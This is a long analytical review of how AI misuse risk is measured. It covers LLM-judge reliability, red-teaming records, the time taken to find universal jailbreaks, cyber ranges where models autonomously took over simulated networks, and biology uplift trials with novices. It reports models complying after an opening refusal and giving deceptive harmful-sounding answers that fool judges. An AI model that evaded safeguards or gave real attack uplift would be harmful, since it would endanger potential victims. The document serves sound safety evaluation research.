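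The more times an attacker repeats a request, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count at least one answer as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request. This effect may explain part of the measured success of some attacks that look powerful.

Human validation studies have reported better results for LLM judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), agreement between LLM judges and three human annotators reached a κ of 0.71 for models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, matching or exceeding the agreement among the annotators. The sample had only 80 items, balanced across types of failure. Differences in the material judged may explain the conflict with the *Coin Flip* audit. A judge can work well on one set of answers and badly on another, so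 a good validation score doesn't necessarily apply to a new model or jailbreak.

Automated judges can also agree with people about whether a model complied but miss whether its answer would work. To test this, Li and colleagues changed critical values, such as a temperature or a concentration, in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would fail. A useful measure of danger should have fallen sharply, but scores from judges that gave a single overall rating barely moved. Another automated scorer, DeepReject, gave higher scores when the researchers inserted irrelevant pseudoscientific steps and citations.

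The *Coin Flip* paper reviews earlier studies with similar results. Two of them, one by Mei and colleagues and one by Yan and colleagues, found that a large share of supposed jailbreak successes were invented or practically useless. Panfilov and colleagues found that models sometimes produce deceptive answers that sound harmful, and that these fool the judges. A person who followed such an answer might waste time and money on a plan that fails, yet the test would record a success for the attacker.

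Li and colleagues got better results from an automated judge by checking each answer against a list of necessary steps and searching the web for each of its technical claims. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, agreement with the experts rose from 0.548 to 0.764 on executability and from 0.397 to 0.722 on added risk, measured by a version of κ that penalises large differences more. The paper's headline comparison, with rival scoring methods, is less informative because the target was an expert score built with Li and colleagues' own formula.

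Automated judges can also underrate harmful answers. StrongREJECT, a widely used scorer, gave answers much lower harm scores when Li and colleagues added safety warnings without changing the dangerous content. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a study of 50 medical answers, four LLM judges had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Voting can cancel out judges' random mistakes but not the mistakes they all share, and adding more judges in this study didn't make the ratings more valid.

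The κ between the two clinicians was only 0.47, partly because most answers fell into one category. With a κ this low, it is hard to use their ratings to measure how far a judge errs.

### Rating usefulness to an offender

In some tests, raters now score how much an answer would help an offender, which can change which models look dangerous. In SciHazard, OpenAI's older model o3 refused 82.2% of the harmful questions, while GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8%. But o3's answers had an average harm score of 3.37 out of 5, against 1.78 for GPT-5.4. With refusals counted as zero, o3 still looks safer overall (0.60 against 1.44), but someone who persists until it answers might get more help from it than from GPT-5.4. These scores are an LLM judge's estimates of usefulness, and nobody was observed using the answers.

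*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The institute worked with law enforcement and policy experts to write sequences of 12 prompts that follow a crime from planning to expansion. Half the prompts stated a criminal purpose, and half asked for the same information with an innocent-sounding reason. The study included 20,088 evaluations.

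An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. *Actionability* measured whether the model produced material ready for use in a crime. *Information access* measured whether the model gathered information better than a web search would. An information access score of 2 meant the answer was equivalent to basic search results.

On actionability, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. Models whose safeguards third parties had removed were more helpful, with 22.5% of their answers scoring 4 or more on actionability. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute concluded that current text models provide "limited operational uplift for fraud".

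The institute inferred this uplift from ratings, without having anyone attempt a simulated fraud with and without a model. The experts didn't run web searches either, but relied on their intuition about what a search would find, a weakness that Mai and colleagues acknowledge. The judge agreed reasonably well with the experts. On actionability, α was 0.721 between the judge and the experts and 0.847 between the experts themselves; on information access, the figures were 0.787 and 0.757. But this agreement only measures how consistently they applied the rubric. One answer to a request for dating-profile backstories scored 4 on actionability although it also advised the user to be "authentic and honest". To find out whether the profile would deceive anyone, researchers would have to see how potential victims responded to it.

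The averages could understate the help available to an offender, who is free to use whichever wording and model work best. The innocent-sounding prompts, for example, raised scores by 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access. The test could also understate the help because its prompts were fixed, so the simulated offender couldn't ask for a correction or follow up on a promising answer. However, an experienced fraudster may already have better scripts than the model's, in which case even a high-scoring answer would add little.

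Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, reached a much more alarming conclusion in July 2026. For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), it put almost 2,500 single prompts in English to 27 models and judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which a careless grader could count as safe. (The same release counts real cases in which AI assisted violence, which are a separate kind of evidence.)

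If all the usable help came from answers that weren't full refusals, roughly a quarter of those answers gave nothing useful beyond what a search would provide. That is a good reason to score usefulness separately from compliance.

This pilot had a stronger baseline than the fraud study. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that his team used automated searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. He says graders must also check the accuracy of answers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, because a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

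This still compares the model's answers with search results, not people who used one with people who used the other. A reader might misunderstand the model's answer, or might learn more from the search results than the graders expected. Hadley doesn't say whether people or a model did the grading, or how often the graders agreed. He calls every figure a lower bound because the testers asked each question once and didn't use jailbreaks. That argument holds for how often models comply, but not for uplift, since graders can overestimate how much an answer would help. The pilot also covered only 26 of about 150 types of terrorist misuse, and a different selection could raise or lower the one-third figure.

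The two organisations' numbers differ less than their conclusions. In the fraud study, the judge gave 32.5% of answers a score of 3 or more on information access, which means it rated them better than basic search results. The proportion was almost the same in the terrorism pilot. The institute emphasised that most answers were no better than a search, while Tech Against Terrorism emphasised that many were better. The subjects, prompts and models differ, so the match may be a coincidence, and help with a mass-casualty attack is plainly worse than help with a scam. But the share of answers rated better than a search isn't enough to determine whether the risk is limited or unacceptable without the other terms in the formula for extra harm.

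DualChem, the newest of the three tests, consists of chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The data company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts compiled the 600 questions and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models' ratings of the severity of the dual-use risk differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised a possible dual use, and the balance of risk and benefit made no clear difference to whether they answered.

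Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The work FedScoop describes compares models' answers and severity ratings with those of experts and includes no novices, so any uplift again has to be inferred. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. A novice might gain less than the best answers suggest, because they may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. A trained chemist could discard the wrong answers but may not need the model's help.

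### Whether expert labels are the only ethical option

Defenders of expert labels argue that they are the only ethical option for the worst acts. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to release a pathogen or plan a massacre and count how many succeed, and the same applies to some psychological harms. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that uses simulated conversations, which is much easier to justify ethically than trying to radicalise real people.

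This argument rules out experiments on the complete act, but researchers can still study many of the steps leading to it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study with human participants for *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Scale Labs, part of the company behind DualChem, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on a trial of computer-based biology tasks that compared novices using language models with novices limited to internet search. Researchers can also run fraud experiments with consenting participants, and Mai and colleagues themselves call for comparisons with human performance.

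Testers can check some of what raters miss without recruiting participants. They can run real web searches, as Tech Against Terrorism did, instead of guessing what the searches would find. Specialists can check whether a procedure contains a fatal error without anyone carrying it out, though this takes time. When a rubric omits these checks, cost or the test's purpose is a more likely reason than ethics.

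Even when researchers must rely on labels for the real act, they can test the labellers on a harmless substitute. Experts could rate several models' answers on a benign laboratory or coding task, and novices could then attempt the task with those answers or with ordinary search. If the answers that experts rated most useful didn't help the novices most, there would be less reason to trust similar ratings of dangerous answers. A match would give those ratings some support, though the dangerous task might require skills that the substitute doesn't. The published descriptions of the fraud framework, the terrorism pilot and DualChem include no such check.

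## Red-teaming records and expert threat analysis

Unlike raters, who judge answers that someone else has collected, red-teamers have to get harmful answers themselves from a model whose developer has tried to prevent them. They therefore test how well a safeguard holds against a person who adapts.

### What a finding establishes

A red-teaming exercise produces a list of findings. In the crossword example, a finding would consist of the tester's messages, the solution the chatbot should have withheld, and perhaps a note on which safeguard failed. The finding proves that one person got the solution once. So in the formula for extra harm, c (the share of attempts the model assists) is above zero for anyone who does what the tester did.

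Turning that finding into a rate requires knowing how many failed attempts came before it. A tester may file the same report whether they succeed on the third try or the three-thousandth. Like a rater's label, a finding also doesn't measure p1 and p0 (the chances of success with and without the model), because the exercise ends once the model produces its output. Testers could attempt the same task with only a search engine to supply the baseline that Vaccaro and colleagues find missing. But many red-teamers are experts, so their baseline would overstate a novice's chance of success.

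How long testers take to find a bypass is more informative than the fact that they find one. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), every system that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. However, the time its red-teamers took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

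The 40-fold rise is in the time specialists took to discover a jailbreak. A less skilled offender might need weeks or give up, but might also copy a jailbreak that someone else has shared, which takes minutes however long the discovery took. The rise could therefore reduce c a great deal or hardly at all.

### Testers' time and published methods

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six early red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects could go untested. If a record listed forty findings about insults and none about poisons, for example, that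 might only mean that insults were quicker to produce.

All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Testers published examples of harmful output in only three cases, and a full dataset (38,961 attacks) in one. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater". They had to rely on public reports, though, so they may have missed more careful work that developers do in private.

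Some of these criticisms still apply in 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the summaries of red-teaming in recent system cards as terse and almost impossible to reproduce. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra summarises in a few sentences its internal and external jailbreak testing, checks against previously discovered jailbreaks and new automated attacks, and doesn't give testers' hours or the number of attempts. Outside testers also still have little time. The speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says the institute turned to automated tests partly because it often has only a short window with a model before release.

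Other reporting has improved. *Path to Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. If the tests consist of attacks that OpenAI already knew about, they work like a static benchmark and can't show how the model would handle a new one. SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra, a follow-up that Feffer and colleagues often found missing, and Gray Swan's break rates show how often attacks fail.

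### A risk framework for cyberattacks

Expert threat analysis tries to estimate, by judgement, the parts of risk that tests don't measure. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) starts from conventional risk assessment, in which analysts identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A cyber benchmark identifies a hazard and partly informs the estimate of its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

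The other factors that determine frequency concern the attackers' operations. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether the model would cut attackers' costs, let them pursue many more victims at once, require little expertise, or help them evade defences. To assess impact, they ask who would adopt the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't attack before.

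Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though language models can write such messages cheaply and fluently. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited attackers, but they accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models. The counts are also weak evidence about harm, since they don't show how many people each message deceived.

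For their case study, they wrote 100 requests for everyday technical help that an attacker might want from a chatbot, such as finding a bug in a script. They based the requests on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They tested three models of the time on these and on requests from two existing benchmarks.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
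| Compliance, HarmBench cybercrime requests | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Compliance, CyberSecEval 2 sample | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Compliance, everyday technical requests | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Correct answers, everyday technical requests | 55% | 52% | 33% |

HarmBench would have given a badly misleading estimate of c for this kind of help. Claude complied with the everyday requests nearly 12 times as often as with HarmBench's openly criminal ones. Gemini was by far the most compliant model on HarmBench but the least compliant on the everyday requests, though its gap from Claude on those requests is within the margin of error.

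Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, despite compliance of about 90% and accuracy of about 50%. They thought the chatbots sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill, but didn't enable a complete novice to carry out an attack or an expert to attack on a much larger scale. This reading is reasonable but rests on their judgement. They didn't observe any attackers, and they measured neither p0 nor the number of people who would try. The test was also small, included no requests about gaining initial access to a network, and partly relied on matching expected phrases to mark answers correct.

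Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that testers should track many capabilities as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which will become dangerous. They answer that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. They cite research on images altered by computation to fool image classifiers, which led to thousands of papers but no documented attacks that caused harm. Later events give the objection some support. The paper appeared before the AI-assisted espionage campaign of 2025, at a time when attack agents often required custom software and great skill to build. Its "moderate" verdict covered only chat assistants, and they warned that automating later stages of an attack could raise the risk considerably.

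### Simulated network attacks

Testers now measure that kind of automation with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model attacks by itself. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress.

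In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, with Anthropic's model finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 37% of the time. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete.

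These ranges had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. If a defender had an independent 5% chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps, about four in five otherwise successful attacks would fail. But a model might set off fewer alarms if they had consequences, so we can't estimate its success against defenders just by scaling down the undefended result. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender to the simulated network, and in some set-ups the defender kept the attacking agent from reaching any of its targets.

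AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker, who must gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company's network. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a success was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked evaluators to include economic figures like these because people are more likely to use cheap attacks.

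The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the lower end of a 95% interval for its true success rate on this network at about 74%. Because every run attacked the same network, the results can't be used to estimate what share of other networks the model could break into.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the other limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

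The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' capability, because a larger budget or a human guide might improve their performance. But the models could do worse against real companies, where safeguards and security teams could stop an attack that worked in the simulation. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Skilled criminals already break into corporate networks without these models, so p0 isn't zero, and the gain from using one is unknown.

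Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

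Haigh's estimate draws on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, which is information a range can't provide. But expert judgement has a mixed record here. AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. People who expected language models to cause an immediate surge in phishing overestimated the models' effect, perhaps because they knew more about the models than about the criminals' business.

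### When a single finding is enough

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it is meant to find flaws and shouldn't have to estimate harm. Feffer and colleagues say all six exercises they examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also cite Wood and Duggan's warning that people may share less about vulnerabilities if they think of red-teaming as an audit.

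A single finding can be enough to justify action, most clearly when it is a software flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two *zero-days*, flaws previously unknown to the software's maintainers, during an OpenAI test, and that OpenAI was disclosing them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside tester's account, describes further zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Maintainers don't need to know how many attackers would have found the same flaws to decide whether to fix them. For example, a $20,000 repair is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 million break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points.

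Developers need more evidence of harm when a fix would also block legitimate users. A developer could make its chatbot refuse all the everyday technical requests in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test, but that would also turn away the many administrators and programmers who ask similar questions. One harmful use wouldn't justify such a broad restriction unless the harm were extreme. To decide, the developer needs to know how much the answers help attackers and how many of the people asking are attackers.

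A finding can also disprove a general claim. One successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be broken, and one solved task shows that a model can do it. Showing that a model has reached a threshold that requires breadth takes more evidence. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is to produce working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and two zero-days would not establish that. In August 2026, OpenAI nonetheless announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level, and by September it planned to limit the model's release because of its hacking ability. A developer can sensibly take precautions on evidence too weak to prove the danger, particularly when it can relax them later.

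An exercise that finds nothing justifies much less confidence, because its value depends on how hard the testers tried. If AISI's specialists need several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a similarly skilled team that stopped after one hour would probably report none.

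## Trials of novices working at a computer

Unlike red-teaming, an uplift trial measures how well people do at a task, so it can estimate p1 and p0 (the chances of success with and without a model). In the cheapest and safest version, participants work only at a computer. They might answer hard biology questions or write an attack plan that experts grade and nobody carries out.

### The three conditions

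Suppose a developer tests the crossword chatbot under the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Contestants without the chatbot solve 20% of the clues (H), the chatbot alone solves 60% (AI), and contestants with the chatbot solve 45% (HAI):

uplift ratio: U = HAI / H = 45 / 20 = 2.25

synergy ratio: S = HAI / max(H, AI) = 45 / 60 = 0.75

U is above 1 when people do better with the model than without it. S is above 1 when people and the model together do better than either does alone. The contestants here did much better with the chatbot, but they would have done even better by copying its answers.

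It is hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use a commercial chatbot at home after the day's session. Both would improve the controls' results and make U too small.

Researchers also have to decide what the control group may use. A control group with only a search engine shows what language models add in general. If offenders can already use last year's models, a control group with last year's model gives a better estimate of what a new release adds. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The interviewees described the same difficulty with baselines that shift as new models are released, and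 some models changed during a study.

The task is usually a *proxy task*, a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating both tasks on 18 characteristics, such as the expertise and materials they require, and using the ratings to calculate how similar they are. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They chose the parameters only for illustration, and with the same parameters a proxy with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. To estimate real parameters, researchers would need pairs of tasks on which they had measured uplift, and they can't ethically measure it on the most dangerous tasks.

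The standard for "valid" in that example is also low. It requires a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, so proxy uplift could account for as little as 6% of the variation in target uplift.

### Where the uplift ratio breaks down

Suppose 25 people attempt a task with a model and one succeeds, while none of the 25 controls does. The controls' success rate, H, is zero, so U, which divides by H, is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call an infinite U a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable into a threat, and think it deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

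But the model may have made no difference, with exactly one of the 50 people able to do the task anyway. Random assignment would put that person in the assisted group half the time, making U infinite, and in the control group the other half, making U zero. The difference in success rates is only 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +20.

When the controls do well, by contrast, the ratio can't be large. If half of them succeed, U can't exceed 2 even if the model makes success certain. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect, but on a pass-or-fail task U can reach 5 only if at most 20% of the controls succeed.

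The difference p1 − p0 is more useful than the ratio p1 / p0 for estimating harm, because the formula for extra harm contains the difference. A model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% has a U of 10 and adds 9 successes per 1,000 attempts. One that raises it from 30% to 60% has a U of only 2 but adds 300 successes per 1,000 attempts.

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio partly because it has no units, so researchers can compare trials that use different scores. This works for success rates, but less well for experts' grades. If the average grades are 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, U is 1.5. If the experts had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the grades would be 5 and 7, and U would be 1.4 for the same work. A trial that reports H, HAI and an interval for the difference avoids most of these problems.

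### Biology questions with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Scale Labs and SecureBio trial. The researchers tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and technology, such as English or film. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using several language models on one task and only the internet on the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of these conditions, usually for a single long coding or design task.

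The assisted participants could use several of the best models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Today's models are considerably stronger.

According to the paper's abstract, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. This fits the paper's adjusted accuracies, which were about 5% for controls and over 17% for novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows with the controls' accuracy. If the controls had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 81%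 with models, only 1.6 times as high.

The scores on individual tests also show how much depends on the measure:

| Test | Internet only | With models | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 0.23 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 0.61 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | −0.05 |

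The models helped more with virology than with pathogens when measured by ratio, but more with pathogens when measured by difference, so Zhang and colleagues describe the pathogen gap as larger. Both groups scored zero on Evasion, another coding task, so U is undefined there.

The gains on most tests are too large to dismiss, but ten people supplied all the results on six of the eight test sets. Most of them were hourly staff, and some of the 57 had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would. The participants also had no financial reason to do well, and a determined offender might try harder.

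Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. On the pathogen test, for example, the novices scored 0.413 and the experts 0.310. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The extra time could explain some of the novices' advantage, so the result is weak evidence that a model raises novices to expert level.

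The trial's outcomes are benchmark questions. It shows that people answer such questions much better with a model, which a test of the model alone can't show, but it doesn't link their answers to any act. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the general risk that a trial's outcomes may cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier. That risk applies here because language models are best at answering written questions. When Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices do the work by hand in a laboratory, those with models completed it no more often than the controls.

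Even on written tasks, most of the assisted novices' answers were wrong, and the novices often didn't know it. When they reported 100% confidence, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident controls. An offender who acted only on answers they felt sure of would still often act on a wrong one.

### The test on which models didn't help

Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour, six-part virus design task, was the only one of the eight test sets on which assisted novices didn't outscore the controls. The assisted novices did better on one part, worse on three, and slightly worse overall.

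Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper and two hours to study it. On the other tests, novices had to work out what to look for, find it and then understand it. If this explanation is right, much of the uplift on those tests may have come from help with finding and selecting information, and a model would add less for someone who already had the right document. For misuse, p0 would then depend heavily on how easily a novice could find that document without a model.

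The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some of the models refused to help. A better test would give the paper to a random half of each group. If the models helped only the people without the paper, the explanation would have much stronger support.

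### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with model assistance. In molecular biology, the model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices scored 0.253, a synergy ratio of 0.51. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422, a ratio of 0.70. A developer who assumed that assisted novices would perform as well as the model would have overestimated their scores on both tests.

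The participants' notes offer a partial explanation. Most asked a model directly for answers, but most also tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who overrules a model that is better at biology will usually make the answer worse.

The measured uplift is a poor upper limit because a user who pasted in each question and copied the best model's answer might have beaten the average participant, and people may learn to do this as they gain experience. But copying answers only works when the task is to produce text. Someone who has to buy equipment or keep cells alive can't delegate the whole job to a chatbot.

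The one apparent case of synergy was on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But the set had only 18 questions, with one participant on each, so the difference was little more than one answer. The researchers also stopped collecting data on the exam early because some participants had found its questions online.

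### What the trial found about safeguards

The abstract also claims that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. On its website, Scale AI describes nearly 90% of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers". The figure comes from free-text notes that participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question. A language model labelled the notes that mentioned a struggle with safety filters. It applied the label to 10.4%. The 89.6% is everyone else, including people who never mentioned safeguards.

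The same language model labelled 24.7% of the assisted group as having encountered a refusal. It also gave that label to 22.1% of the control group, who had no model to refuse them, so its labels are weak evidence about refusals.

Refusals also depend on the kind of question. Brown and colleagues found with WMDP that models rarely refuse biology questions that a student might ask, and much of this trial consisted of similar material. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models alone on the virus design exercise, two refused most or all of the prompts. Safeguards that allow exam questions may still block more openly dangerous requests. The trial therefore gives little information about c, the share of harmful attempts that a model assists.

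### Earlier trials of attack planning

Other trials have asked people to write plans instead of answering questions. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the public results and expressed most of them as uplift ratios:

| Trial | Sample | Model | U | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning a biological attack | 15 teams | Models of 2023 | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, research for a biological threat | 100 people | GPT-4 | 1.15 | No |
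| Anthropic, plans for acquiring bioweapons | Not given | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, a later trial of the same kind | Not given | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |

The ratio U seems to rise with newer models, but the organisations used different tasks, participants and scoring, so the trend could have other causes. U also varied between two Anthropic trials that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same kind of task. It was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other. This difference could have come entirely from the control groups. If both assisted groups had scored 42 points, controls who scored 20 in one trial and 28 in the other would produce exactly these ratios. The model would have exceeded a safety threshold of U = 2 in only one of the trials.

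Without sample sizes, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether chance alone could explain the gap. Differences in the participants or the grading might also have caused it. The table also doesn't establish that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did. One result was significant and the other wasn't, but the difference between them could still be due to chance.

Anthropic's later trial of virus reconstruction shows why the choice of baseline matters. Vaccaro and colleagues list a U of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all three share a control group, people with Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as people with no model, but only 8% higher than people with Opus 4. The comparison with no model is relevant to whether language models are dangerous in general, and the comparison with Opus 4 is relevant to whether releasing Opus 4.5 added much danger.

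### How many participants a trial needs

Most of these trials were probably too small to support a claim of safety. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for 95% power, using the standard formula for comparing two success rates. The columns on the right are for two thresholds of statistical significance.

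| Success without model | Success with model | U | People per group, threshold 0.05 | People per group, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 77 | 117 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 467 | 712 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 130 | 199 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 715 | 1,091 |

Detecting the same uplift (U) can require six times as many participants when success is rarer, and success should be very rare for the worst kinds of attack. Graded scores usually need fewer participants than pass-or-fail results because partial progress counts, which is one reason trials of planning use them.

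One of Anthropic's trials, on acquiring an infectious virus, had eight people in each condition and found no significant effect. If the outcome had been pass or fail and none of the eight controls had succeeded, at least five of the eight assisted people would have had to succeed for the result to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

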